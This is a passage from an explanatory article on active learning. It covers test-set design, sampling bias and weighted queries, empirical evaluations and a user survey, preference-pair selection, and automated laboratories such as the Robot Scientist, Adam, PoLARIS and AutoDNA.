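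The final reported score should come from a test set that played no part in deciding when to stop. The score of the best round's model is probably a lucky one, because it is the highest of 38 noisy scores.

Even with a good measurement, the hospital has to decide whether more labels are worth the money. If a label costs $10 and the next 200 will probably add half a point, that half point will cost $2,000. Xia and colleagues add that when a language model does some of the work, the budget can include the cost of prompting it.

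### The test set

Before the first round, the hospital should draw a test set at random, have people label it, and keep it out of both training and the choice of queries. Labels from the campaign can't replace this test set, because the model queries the scans it finds hard. It might be right on 92% of all scans but only 60% of those it is about to query. After retraining, it may get nearly all of the queried scans right because it has fitted them. Accuracy on the queried scans, before or after retraining, is therefore not a reliable estimate of the model's accuracy in use.

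A random test set contains few examples of a rare class, so it gives an imprecise estimate of how well the model detects that class. Among 500 scans, only about 25 will be abnormal. If the model finds 20 of them, its true detection rate could be from about 61% to 91%. The hospital can either label a larger test set or sample suspicious scans at a higher, known rate and correct for this when calculating the detection rate.

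To tell whether choosing the scans was worthwhile, the hospital would need to compare its model's accuracy with that of a model trained on a random sample of similar size. Lowell and colleagues point out that collecting such a sample defeats the purpose of active learning, which was to avoid paying for it. They also found that a small trial at the start isn't a reliable substitute, since a method that leads early can fall behind later. The decision whether to use active learning at all therefore depends heavily on experiments with existing datasets, where every label is already available.

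### A boundary that more queries don't correct

Because the learner picks its own training data, it can settle on a bad rule and never request the labels that would show the mistake. This is called sampling bias. Dasgupta gives an example with points on a line, where the learner has to find a single cut-off above which every point is classified as positive. The points form four clusters, here called A to D from left to right.

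- A holds 45% of the data, all negative.
- B holds 5%, all positive.
- C holds 5%. Its left half is negative and its right half positive.
- D holds 45%, all positive.

No single cut-off classifies every point correctly. The best one lies between A and B and misclassifies only the negative half of C, an error rate of 2.5%.

About 35% of random seed sets of ten points contain only points from A and D. The learner then places its cut-off roughly halfway between them, which is inside C. It queries points in C because the points closest to the cut-off are the most uncertain. Their labels move the cut-off to the middle of C, where it separates that cluster perfectly, and every later query is also in C. The learner never queries B, which it labels negative with high confidence. Its final error is 5%, twice the lowest possible, however many labels it requests.

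The loop appears to have succeeded, because the cut-off has stopped moving and the latest labels agree with it. An algorithmic stopping rule would end the labelling here. A random test set would reveal the 5% error, but not that 2.5% was possible. The best clue is that the model is confident about every point it gets wrong. In 100 random spot checks, about five points would come from B, and the model would get all of them wrong.

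A larger seed set helps, but it needs 59 random labels for a 95% chance of including even one point from B. If B held 0.5% of the data instead of 5%, it would need 598. Dasgupta notes that DHM, the algorithm that keeps every hypothesis with close to the lowest error, avoids this problem. It retains every cut-off between A and D, so the hypotheses still disagree about B and the learner queries it.

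### Random queries with weights

Another repair is to give every point some chance of a query and then correct for the unequal chances. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, analyse a method of this type. For each input $x_i$, the learner sets a probability $P_i$ and queries the label with that probability. If it makes the query, the label gets a weight of $1/P_i$, so a point queried with probability 0.1 counts ten times. The estimated error of a hypothesis $h$ after $n$ inputs is

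$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q_i}{P_i}\, \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i],$$

where $Q_i$ is 1 if the learner made the query and 0 if it didn't. A point enters the sum with probability $P_i$ and then counts $1/P_i$ times, so on average it counts exactly once. The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as no $P_i$ is zero.

Suppose the learner in the cluster example sees 1,000 points. It always queries C and queries everything else with probability 0.1.

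| Cluster | Points | Query probability | Expected labels | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 0.1 | 45 | 450 |
| B | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 450 | 0.1 | 45 | 450 |

A cut-off in the middle of C gets the five labels from B wrong. The best cut-off gets 25 labels from C wrong. If the learner counted every mistake equally, it would choose the worse cut-off even with the labels from B. With weights, the mistakes on B add up to 50 and those on C to 25, so the learner chooses the best cut-off, using about 145 labels instead of 1,000.

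A more flexible model could fit both B and C, so the weights would matter less. It would still need some labels from B, and the random queries supply them.

The correction works on average, but any one campaign may be unlucky. In the example, the learner receives two or fewer labels from B about 11% of the time, and it then still picks the worse cut-off. If it lowered the query probability outside C to 0.01, it would receive no labels from B about 60% of the time. The rest of the time, each label from B would count as 100 points, making the cluster look at least twice its real size. Beygelzimer and colleagues also note that unbiased estimates are reliable only if their variance isn't too large.

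Their algorithm sets the probabilities as follows.

1. Find the hypothesis with the lowest weighted error so far.
2. Find the best hypothesis that gives the new input the opposite label.
3. If the two errors are close, query the label.
4. If the second error is higher by a gap $G$, query with a probability that shrinks as $G$ and the number of inputs grow.

After $n$ inputs, the resulting rule has about the same guaranteed error as one trained on all $n$ labels. The main term in the expected number of queries is $2\theta\nu n$, where $\theta$ is the disagreement coefficient and $\nu$ is the error of the best hypothesis. With $\theta = 2$ and $\nu = 0.05$, this term equals a fifth of the labels, and the remaining terms grow more slowly with $n$.

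The hospital could borrow the idea without running the full algorithm. It could draw each batch at random instead of taking the top-scoring scans, give higher-scoring scans a higher probability of being drawn, and record those probabilities. With these records, it could also reuse the labels later, because the weighted error is unbiased for any hypothesis, including one from a different type of model.

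### Doubts from experiments between 2018 and 2021

Lowell and colleagues simulated labelling campaigns on four text-classification datasets, with three types of classifier and three acquisition functions: entropy, committee disagreement and a version of BALD. They also ran a fair random-sampling baseline. They used a seed set of 2.5% of the pool, tested on a random 20% of each dataset, and averaged each result over ten runs.

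Active learning beat random sampling in 39 of the 64 comparisons in their tables (60.9%). That majority depends on one dataset. Active learning won all 16 comparisons on sorting statements into objective and subjective, but only 23 of the 48 on the other three datasets. At least one acquisition function beat random sampling for three-quarters of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size, but someone running a real campaign has to pick a function in advance.

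Even where active learning beat random sampling, the gains were modest. On the objective-or-subjective task, a neural network trained on 10% of the pool reached 85.3% accuracy when the examples were chosen at random and 86.3% when they were chosen by entropy. With 20% of the pool chosen at random, it reached 87.9%. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of the data, the network would have needed about 13% of the pool, chosen at random, to reach 86.3%, so choosing by entropy saved roughly a quarter of the labels. A similar calculation for one of the experiments on tagging the names of people and places in text also gives about a quarter.

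Lowell and colleagues then trained one type of model on examples that another type had chosen for labelling. This matters because a company may keep a labelled dataset for years while replacing its models often. The second model did better with these examples than with a random sample in only 37.5% of cases. In one of the worst, a classifier of customer reviews scored 73.6% with randomly chosen examples and 65.7% with examples chosen by a committee of neural networks. In name tagging, however, the chosen examples usually remained useful to the other model.

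Settles had predicted this problem. According to *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023), researchers still rarely test whether a chosen training set helps a second model. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues did so for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023), with more encouraging results. They found that moving a dataset from one pretrained transformer to another was generally reasonable, and worked better with methods that led the two models to choose examples in a similar order. Labels are therefore probably safer to reuse if the new model closely resembles the old one.

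Mittal and colleagues tested whether active learning's gains in image classification depended on weak training. They compared several active methods with random selection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 small images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Without data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as crops and flips, the best method beat random selection by 3.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100. With modern augmentation, every method improved a great deal, and the active methods finished within 0.4 points of one another on CIFAR-10.

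Using the unlabelled images for training made a larger difference than choosing which ones to label. With 5,000 random labels, a semi-supervised method almost matched what active learning achieved with 20,000 chosen ones. Combining the two approaches added up to 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it struggled to match random selection. Results were even worse when the learner began with only 250 or 500 labels and added the same number each round. No active method then consistently beat the random baseline, and some did considerably worse. These are averages over only two or three runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the effect of semi-supervised training is far too large for that.

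Karamcheti and colleagues compared eight active methods with random sampling on visual question answering, in which a model answers written questions about a picture. They used five models and four datasets. The active methods almost never beat random sampling. The main exception was the least-confidence score, which gave one model a slight gain on a small set of questions about sports.

To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and tracked the probability it gave to each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the questions, the probability stayed low throughout. Some of these questions required reading text in the picture, which the models couldn't do, and others required outside knowledge or had several correct answers. The paper calls these questions collective outliers because they formed large groups. The active methods queried them first. The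 models were uncertain or disagreed about them, and methods based on coverage picked them because they looked different from the rest.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly these outliers, active learning needed a half to a third as many labels as random selection. The gain was smaller when they removed a quarter, and smaller again when they removed a tenth. The outliers explain the failure well, but removing them isn't a usable remedy because finding them required every label in the pool. Two features of the experiment also made a null result more likely. Each batch was 10% of the pool, or about 40,000 questions on one dataset, so the learner had few chances to adjust. And on that dataset, going from half of the labels to all of them raised accuracy by only 2%, so better selection could gain little.

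Which questions count as outliers also depends on the model. A newer model that can read text in pictures could learn from many of the questions that were useless in 2021. The hospital's equivalent would be scans too blurred for anyone to grade. If radiologists mark a growing share of each batch as unreadable, or accuracy on the test set stays flat while the model keeps selecting one type of scan, collective outliers are a likely cause.

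Later results are mixed. Romberg and colleagues cite several papers reporting considerable improvements from combining active learning with language models. They also cite 2024 work by Ghose and Nguyen on the fragility of active learners for text classification as evidence that a project can still do worse than with random sampling. The 2025 chest X-ray study favoured choosing scans, but not conclusively.

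### What people who use it report

The 2025 survey results are more favourable than the experimental ones. Romberg and colleagues found that 63 respondents had used active learning, and examined 33 projects in detail. Respondents considered 91% of these projects successful and said active learning had been effective in 67%. Twenty-eight of the people who ran them would use it again. Most had used simple tools, usually uncertainty sampling with a fairly small language model such as BERT, and only two had used a model with more than a billion parameters.

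None of this comes from a comparison with random sampling. A project can succeed because its labels were good, whichever examples the model chose, and few respondents would have had a random baseline to check this against. The sample also leans towards enthusiasts, since the researchers personally invited 601 people who had co-authored papers on active learning. The survey is better evidence about what goes wrong. Users most often named hard annotation cases as an obstacle, which is expected because the method selects borderline examples. Where active learning had been less effective than they had hoped, they blamed a lack of suitable tools (24%), the effort of setting it up (21%) and poor overall performance (21%). Sampling bias and dependence on a particular model or dataset each came up in 15% of answers.

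Among people who had never used active learning, 49% said they lacked the expertise and 25% hadn't heard of it. Only 14% doubted that it worked. Romberg and colleagues conclude that the main barriers have changed little since a similar survey in 2009: complicated set-up, poor tools and uncertainty about whether active learning will reduce costs.

### Choosing examples for a prompt

With a large language model, a user can put a few worked examples in the prompt instead of retraining the model. Osman and colleagues tried choosing these examples by the model's internal activations, with little success. On a set of school science questions, they tried each of 1,119 candidate examples with each of 1,172 test questions, about 1.3 million prompts in all. The method had an advantage in this test because they computed the activation scores from the same questions they used to measure accuracy, which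 a real user wouldn't have in advance.

Even so, the best candidate was never the one with the highest, middle or lowest score. Some examples made the model less accurate than it was with no example. Osman and colleagues had no separate random baseline, but because they measured every candidate, they could show the accuracy of the median one, which indicates how well a typical random choice would do.

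### Google's advertising labels

The largest reduction in training data in recent reports comes from industry. Google Research's post *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) is about a system for detecting unsafe advertisements. A 10,000-fold reduction would turn a million training examples into 100. In a summary with the same title, the blogger joejoe1313 (2025) reports that performance stayed the same or improved, and lists the steps.

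1. A language model labels a large pool, with few or no worked examples to guide it.
2. A clustering program finds places where examples the model called positive overlap with examples it called negative.
3. Experts label only these confusing cases.
4. Engineers train the model on the experts' labels, look for new overlaps and repeat until the model's agreement with the experts stops improving.

The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

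$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the model and the experts agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. It suits rare classes better than plain accuracy does. If the model and the experts each flag 5% of advertisements, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. An actual agreement of 92% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.16, while 99% gives 0.89.

joejoe1313 mentions no random baseline, and without one the reduction doesn't measure the value of choosing examples. A fair baseline would give the same experts the same number of random advertisements. If the older, larger training set had cheaper and less accurate labels, much of the improvement could come from the experts. Random selection would probably do badly in this case, because few advertisements break the rules. A second baseline could therefore draw at random from advertisements that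 the model had already flagged. If the borderline examples also beat that, the credit would belong to the method of choosing them.

It also matters which examples the engineers used to calculate kappa. Agreement on confusing cases alone would say little about agreement on ordinary advertisements.

### Choosing which answers people compare

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. From many such comparisons, developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

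$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

There are far more possible comparisons than people can make. With 10,000 prompts and eight answers to each, there are 280,000 pairs. Each pair can be treated as an unlabelled input with two possible labels, so the usual methods of scoring queries for classification apply. Uncertainty sampling picks pairs to which the reward model gives nearly equal scores. In many of these pairs, the answers will be of about the same quality, so a person's choice will be nearly random and the reward model will learn little from it.

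Expected information gain avoids these ties by favouring pairs on which several reward models disagree. The developers still have to spread each batch across different prompts, because the 28 pairs from a single prompt can all score highly for the same reason.

Xia and colleagues name two methods from 2024, APL and BAL-PM, that apply active learning to preference data by asking annotators to compare or rank several outputs. They report no savings and don't mention a random baseline, so their description isn't evidence that choosing pairs saves labels. A fair test would be to train the same reward model once on chosen pairs and once on an equal number of random pairs, then check both versions on a separate random set of comparisons. The test should also record how long annotators take, because two answers of similar quality are probably slower to judge than a good one and a bad one.

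### A checklist for a claimed saving

1. Is there a random baseline with the same number of labels from the same annotators? If the chosen examples also had better annotators, the comparison can't separate the two effects.
2. Did the baseline get the best available training? Data augmentation, pretraining and semi-supervised learning can each be worth more than a good acquisition function.
3. Did the researchers fix the acquisition function in advance? The best of several will often beat random selection by luck.
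4. Does the test set come from a random sample that the learner had no part in choosing, and does it contain enough members of any rare class that matters?
5. Does the total include every label? The seed set, the validation set and any labels that people used to clean the pool all cost money.
6. How many runs are there, and how much do they vary? A gain of half a point over two or three runs is weak evidence.
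7. Does the saving appear at the budget the user can afford? A method that works after 5,000 labels may do worse than random selection at 250.
8. Will the labels outlast the model? If so, someone should also train a different type of model on them and compare it with one trained on a random sample.
9. Is the saving in labels or in working time? If the chosen examples take a third longer to label, a 25% saving in labels saves no time at all.

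## Running the loop with real experiments

In a laboratory, one answer can take days. Ross King used a system called the Robot Scientist to work out what yeast genes do. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists each round as taking 48 hours, including about six for preparation and at least 24 for the yeast to grow. The robot could run one experiment on each of four mutants per round, so trying all 360 permitted experiments would have taken about half a year.

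Prices also vary much more than they do in labelling. The cheapest nutrient in those experiments cost 10 units and the most expensive, phosphoenol pyruvate, cost 9,375. An acquisition function for a laboratory therefore has to weigh the information expected from an experiment against its price.

Measurements can be wrong, too. If a pipette misses a well, a mutant that should grow may not, and that one failure can eliminate the true hypothesis. As with human oracles, repeating a measurement doesn't correct persistent errors, such as those from a mislabelled bottle.

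The hypotheses also take a different form, each one a statement such as "this gene encodes the enzyme that makes prephenate" rather than a setting of a network's weights. The program may have to write new hypotheses as results come in. If the results contradict every hypothesis, either a measurement is wrong or the list of hypotheses was incomplete.

### Matching genes to reactions

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) tested the loop on the reactions that yeast uses to make the aromatic amino acids tryptophan, phenylalanine and tyrosine. Each reaction needs an enzyme encoded by a gene. The program had a logical model of the pathway but no information about which gene goes with which reaction. Biologists already knew the answers, so the researchers could score the program's conclusions.

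An experiment consists of deleting one gene, adding one or two nutrients to the growth medium and checking whether the yeast grows. Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, gives an example with a mutant that lacks the gene YPR060C. It doesn't grow on the basic medium or with chorismate added, but it grows with prephenate. Yeast normally turns chorismate into prephenate, so the mutant probably lacks the enzyme for that step. Adding phenylpyruvate, which comes later in the pathway, doesn't help because the pathway branches after prephenate, and phenylpyruvate leads to phenylalanine but not to tyrosine.

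The program worked in rounds.

1. List the hypotheses about the gene's function that would explain the growth results so far.
2. Give each hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h)$, based on how compactly it explains those results.
3. For each possible experiment $t$, use the logical model to deduce whether the mutant would grow under each hypothesis. The probability of growth, $p(t)$, is the total probability of the hypotheses that predict it.
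4. Choose the experiment with the lowest expected cost, counting the later experiments it would leave to do.
5. Have the robot run the experiment and measure growth.
6. Discard the hypotheses that predicted the wrong result, and repeat until one is left or the budget of five rounds runs out.

The researchers chose five rounds, or ten days, because simulations had shown that this was enough to solve most of the mutants.

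### Paying more for a better question

Let $C_t$ be the cost of experiment $t$, $H$ the remaining hypotheses and $T$ the experiments not yet done. The lowest expected cost of finding the right hypothesis is

$$EC(H,T) = \min_{t \in T} \left[ C_t + p(t)\,EC(H_{\text{growth}}, T-t) + (1-p(t))\,EC(H_{\text{no growth}}, T-t) \right],$$

where $H_{\text{growth}}$ contains the hypotheses that would survive if the mutant grew, and $H_{\text{no growth}}$ those that would survive if it didn't. Solving this exactly means planning every possible sequence of experiments, which is NP-hard. King and colleagues instead estimated the cost of the later experiments as their average price multiplied by

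$$J_H = \sum_{h \in H} p(h) \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{1}{p(h)} \right\rceil.$$

This is roughly the number of yes-or-no experiments needed to single out one hypothesis. It is 3 for eight equally likely hypotheses, 2 for four and 0 for one. If every experiment cost the same, this rule would lead to much the same choices as maximizing expected information gain.

Suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses and four possible experiments. The prices here come from Aberystwyth's list, but the predictions are invented. Adding phenylpyruvate costs 30 and would produce growth under only one hypothesis. Adding tryptophan, phenylalanine or tyrosine costs 53 each and would produce growth under four of the eight, but each nutrient splits the hypotheses differently.

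- If the program starts with phenylpyruvate, it has a one-in-eight chance of finishing at once. Otherwise, seven hypotheses remain and $J_H$ is 3. The other experiments cost 53 each, so the expected total is $30 + \tfrac{7}{8} \times 3 \times 53 \approx 169$.
- If it starts with tryptophan, four hypotheses remain whatever happens, and $J_H$ is 2. The other experiments cost 45.3 on average, so the expected total is $53 + 2 \times 45.3 \approx 144$.

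The program chooses tryptophan, which costs 23 units more, because the estimated later savings are larger than that. An exact calculation over every sequence of experiments gives an expected total cost of 163 when starting with phenylpyruvate and 153 when starting with tryptophan, so the choice is right, though the advantage is smaller than the estimate suggests. The program's approximation is biased towards even splits. If phenylpyruvate cost only 10, starting with it would be slightly cheaper by the exact calculation (143 against 144), but the program would still choose tryptophan.

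### Comparison with simpler rules and with people

King and colleagues compared this rule with always running the cheapest experiment not yet done and with choosing experiments at random. Their rule cut costs 3-fold compared with choosing the cheapest and 100-fold compared with choosing at random.

The 3-fold figure is better evidence for the value of asking informative questions, because much of the 100-fold saving probably came from avoiding one expensive ingredient, phosphoenol pyruvate, which requires only a price list. Random choice ignores price, and one in five of the permitted experiments used this ingredient. Five random experiments on a mutant have a 69% chance of including at least one of these, and a single one costs as much as 177 experiments with tryptophan.

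The researchers also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. In a passage that Craven quotes, they report no significant difference between the robot and the best human performance in the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy. With only nine people, the test could have missed a moderate difference, and it did not compare costs.

Only nine of the pathway's 22 metabolites (the chemicals its reactions use and produce) were available for experiments. For five of the eight genes tested, the experiments could only narrow the answer to a set of two to four reactions, however well they were chosen, because no available nutrient could distinguish between those reactions. The task was also small. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* (2024) applies the same combination of logical inference and chosen experiments to a metabolic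 model 90 times as complex.

### Adam's new findings and the checks by hand

In 2009, King's group reported on a larger system, Adam, that worked on questions with no known answer. It looked for the genes that encode "orphan" enzymes in yeast. Biologists think the reactions these enzymes catalyze occur in yeast, but nobody has identified the genes. Adam's logical model covered about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites. Its software used standard bioinformatics tools to propose candidate genes, then designed experiments to test them using deletion mutants and nutrient supplements.

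Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day. It measured the density of each culture at least every half hour, whereas the 2004 experiments had recorded only whether yeast grew. The difference matters when two genes do the same job, because deleting one may slow growth without stopping it. Adam made 6,657,024 density measurements and tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no previous evidence passed a statistical test at the 5% level. If all 20 hypotheses had been false, about one would have passed by chance. Ten of the twelve also passed at the 1% level.

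A change in growth is only indirect evidence of what a gene does, so the researchers checked some conclusions by hand. Adam's results linked three genes to an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. The researchers purified the protein that each gene encodes, mixed it with the enzyme's starting materials and confirmed that all three proteins carried out the reaction. Published evidence already supported one of these links, so the direct test covered two of the twelve new findings.

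The researchers also searched the literature on all 20 genes. They found that six hypotheses already had strong evidence, and that Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. These six cases were a useful test, because Adam had reached the published answers without having them. The search also showed that one hypothesis was probably wrong, because the gene's known role in regulating the cell could explain the change in growth.

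*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. The claim is fair if "autonomously" refers to the cycles of hypothesis and experiment. People wrote the model of yeast, decided which kinds of hypotheses and experiments to allow, and kept a technician nearby in case the equipment failed.

### Learning a law or finding the best design

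Adam's experiments were meant to find out what is true, whereas many automated laboratories only look for the best recipe. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* traces this search for recipes to Eve, the robot that King's group built after Adam to search for drugs. Later systems in this line are called self-driving laboratories and include A-Lab, which makes new inorganic materials.

People often describe gaining information and finding the best option in the same terms. A platform called Ada, which makes thin films for solar cells, used Bayesian optimisation to look for the film through which positive charge moves most easily. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* describes Ada as designing experiments to maximise information gain, which is accurate only if "information" means information about which film is best.

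Bayesian optimisation usually starts with a Gaussian process fitted to the results so far. For each untested recipe $x$, the model gives a predicted result $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is large where there are few measurements nearby. A simple acquisition function is the upper confidence bound:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x).$$

A recipe scores highly if its predicted result is good or very uncertain. The user picks $\kappa$, and a larger value leads to more exploration.

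Expected improvement instead measures how far a recipe is likely to beat the best result so far, $f^+$, counting any worse result as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0, f(x) - f^+)\right] = (\mu(x) - f^+)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x) - f^+}{\sigma(x)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the true result for the recipe, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. When measurements are noisy, the highest reading so far probably overstates the true result, so users often set $f^+$ to the model's highest prediction among the recipes already tested. If experiments differ in price, users commonly divide the expected improvement by the price.

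Suppose a laboratory wants to know how temperature affects the brightness of a crystal. The best brightness so far is 80, and measurements have a standard error of 2. The last column of the table gives the information, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \sigma^2/2^2)$, each measurement would provide about the whole curve.

| Next temperature | Predicted brightness | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | UCB ($\kappa = 2$) | Information about the curve |
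|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 °C | 82 | 4 | **2.79** | 90 | 1.16 bits |
| 170 °C | 74 | 10 | 1.69 | **94** | 2.35 bits |
| 220 °C | 40 | 15 | 0.02 | 70 | **2.92 bits** |

A laboratory that wants the brightest crystal should test 150 °C or 170 °C next. The two optimisation scores are highest at different temperatures because $\kappa = 2$ gives quite heavy weight to uncertainty. With $\kappa = 1$, both would be highest at 150 °C. If the laboratory instead wants to learn how temperature affects brightness, it should test 220 °C, although the crystal will almost certainly be dull.

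Because an optimiser concentrates on promising recipes, it can miss a better one in a region where the model wrongly predicts poor results. A learner that maps the whole curve avoids this, but it runs many of its experiments on recipes that nobody would use.

### Getting some of both

Understanding a process can help to improve it. In the University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs*, the materials scientist Sihong Wang describes better performance and deeper understanding as related goals. His team used Polybot, a self-driving laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory, to develop a plastic that conducts both ions and electrons. Software monitored the search and, if progress slowed, gave the researchers the option to change the strategy or the range of designs. The best plastic conducted 150% better than those made with the previous leading technique, and the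 researchers identified two factors behind the gain.

A laboratory can also run experiments mainly to understand a process. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) object that most self-driving laboratories produce good samples without explaining why they are good. In their system, SynAgent, language models run the equipment and revise a written explanation of the process after each experiment. In 18 experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, SynAgent found that crystals begin to form abruptly above a threshold temperature and grow best between 650 and 690 °C. Other laboratories can test that claim more directly than they could test a list of good samples.

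### Chalmers: hypotheses from a database of yeast facts

The closest recent successor to Adam is a yeast system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, on which King also worked. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, began with a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast. Software searched it for patterns, such as "mutants that are sensitive to lithium", then used regression to link these patterns to amino acid levels inside the cells, which produced 1,933 hypotheses. One linked lithium sensitivity to low levels of the amino acid arginine, suggesting that adding arginine would protect the yeast.

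For each of the five amino acids investigated, the system chose to test the hypotheses with the strongest statistical links, rather than looking for the most informative experiment. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that a larger version would need to select hypotheses by how much information they yield per run. As a control for each experiment, the system picked an amino acid that the regression had not linked to the pattern. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, wrote several versions of each plan, chose one and turned it into machine-readable instructions. Robots then only carried out the plan, filling the plates, growing the yeast for 20 hours, measuring its growth and preparing samples for chemical analysis.

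The paper reports results for nine hypotheses. The effect on the yeast's resistance matched the prediction for three, went the opposite way for three and was inconclusive for three. The other checks were whether the added amino acid built up inside the cells and whether its effect differed from the control's. Only the hypothesis about arginine and caffeine passed every check. In yeast exposed to caffeine, each extra millimole of arginine per litre reduced growth by 19% more than expected from the separate effects of the two substances.

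One failed prediction led to a new finding. The system had predicted that the amino acid glutamate would make yeast more sensitive to formic acid, but glutamate made it more resistant. The control, alanine, protected the yeast even more, so the effect wasn't specific to glutamate. The software then searched for chemicals in the cells whose levels predicted growth under formic acid, and picked the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock, aminoadipate. In a new experiment, each millimole per litre of aminoadipate improved growth under formic acid by about 7%, again relative to the separate effects. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast, and a second poison may do less harm to cells already badly damaged. The level of aminoadipate inside the cells also fell, although it was predicted to rise.

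The system tested another hypothesis, that the amino acid proline would reduce resistance to formic acid, without running a new experiment. Proline had served as the control in the aminoadipate experiment, so the result was already in the database, and it didn't support the hypothesis. In active learning, the best query may be one that existing data can answer.

People still prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates between machines and copied files between computers that weren't connected. They also reviewed every proposed experiment for safety before it ran. Brunnsåker and colleagues think more robotics could take over the plate transfers, but they describe automated safety review as a subject of active research.

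### PoLARIS: brighter crystals in 12 hours

PoLARIS, an optimiser at North Carolina State University, makes nanoplatelets, which are light-emitting, sheet-like crystals a few billionths of a metre thick. According to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, the researchers chose the starting materials and set the goal of making the brightest possible crystal without lead or other heavy metals. The software chose the recipes, including the amount of each ingredient, the temperature and the reaction time. The equipment then made each recipe in a tiny droplet flowing through a tube and measured the light the crystals gave off.

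PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, while a single round took the first Robot Scientist two days. With experiments this fast, random selection might also do well. NC State reports that the crystals became brighter and calls the result best in class, but it doesn't say how much brighter they became or compare them with crystals from 120 random recipes. So it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the choice of recipes and how much from the speed of the equipment.

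The researchers also used PoLARIS to study how the ingredients react and how the platelets form. Milad Abolhasani, who led the work, says the system helped his team understand why the best recipe worked. This suggests people worked out at least part of the explanation from the machine's measurements.

Many materials have to meet several requirements at once. *Programmable Light-Driven Color Tuning of Perovskite Quantum Dots* describes a similar droplet system that uses Bayesian optimisation with more than one objective. One recipe may not be best on every measure, so the search usually looks for the best trade-offs, and people choose among them.

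### AutoDNA: many steps and a few decisions

AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses language models to plan and run experiments with DNA (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*). Some of the models search the literature, propose procedures and suggest why a result fell short, while others write the code for the instruments and schedule their use.

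The system made its most important choices while improving a method for building DNA one unit at a time. The user asked for the highest yield first and the shortest time second. The models compared two washing solutions and kept the better one. They then added a detergent and raised the concentrations of a cobalt salt, the enzyme, and the DNA building blocks. The yield per step rose from 93% to 98%, which increases the share of complete eight-unit strands from about 56% to 85%. Finally, the models shortened the reaction time, but they stopped when the yield fell slightly.

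This is optimisation without a numerical acquisition function. The models chose each change by suggesting a cause for the low yield and searching published work for remedies. GPT-5 has since chosen experiments for a cloud laboratory too. A language model can suggest adding a detergent that nobody had listed as an option, whereas Bayesian optimisation normally searches only the variables it has been given. But the models' choices are harder to check than a formula's. Wu and colleagues compare the final yield with an earlier result that people had optimised, not with the yield from another selection method given the same number of experiments. The models could also search the literature, so they may have drawn on that earlier work.

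AutoDNA's largest demonstration involved much less choice. The system stored a 46-byte quotation from Stephen Hawking in 78 short strands of DNA and read it back. The models designed the code that turned letters into DNA and planned the reading stage, but they retrieved their earlier procedure for the writing stage. People refilled the reagents and maintained the equipment. The run took 162.9 hours and 9,365 instrument steps. Nakamura (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, counts 11,382 operations in the storage experiment and reports no errors in the recovered data. AutoDNA's paper appeared in *Nature* on 4 November 2026.

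These totals measure how reliably the equipment can follow a long plan. They include steps such as moving a tube, which don't test a hypothesis. The optimisation, where the results determined what the system tried next, took only five rounds.

Some of AutoDNA's other choices are about how to use the equipment rather than what to learn. When one experiment needed a heater that another was using, the models rewrote the procedure for a different instrument that could hold the same temperature. In the optimisation, the system combined similar procedures and ran them side by side, which cut the time from 1,435 minutes to 399. Scheduling like this produces results sooner, whichever experiments the learner chooses.

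## Letting a language model choose the experiments

AutoDNA's language models chose the experiments themselves, but other laboratories give a language model a smaller role. In some, the model supplies ideas, such as candidate formulas or promising starting points, and a statistical rule picks the experiments. In others, the model sets up a Bayesian optimiser's search, monitors it for problems and changes the settings when progress stalls.

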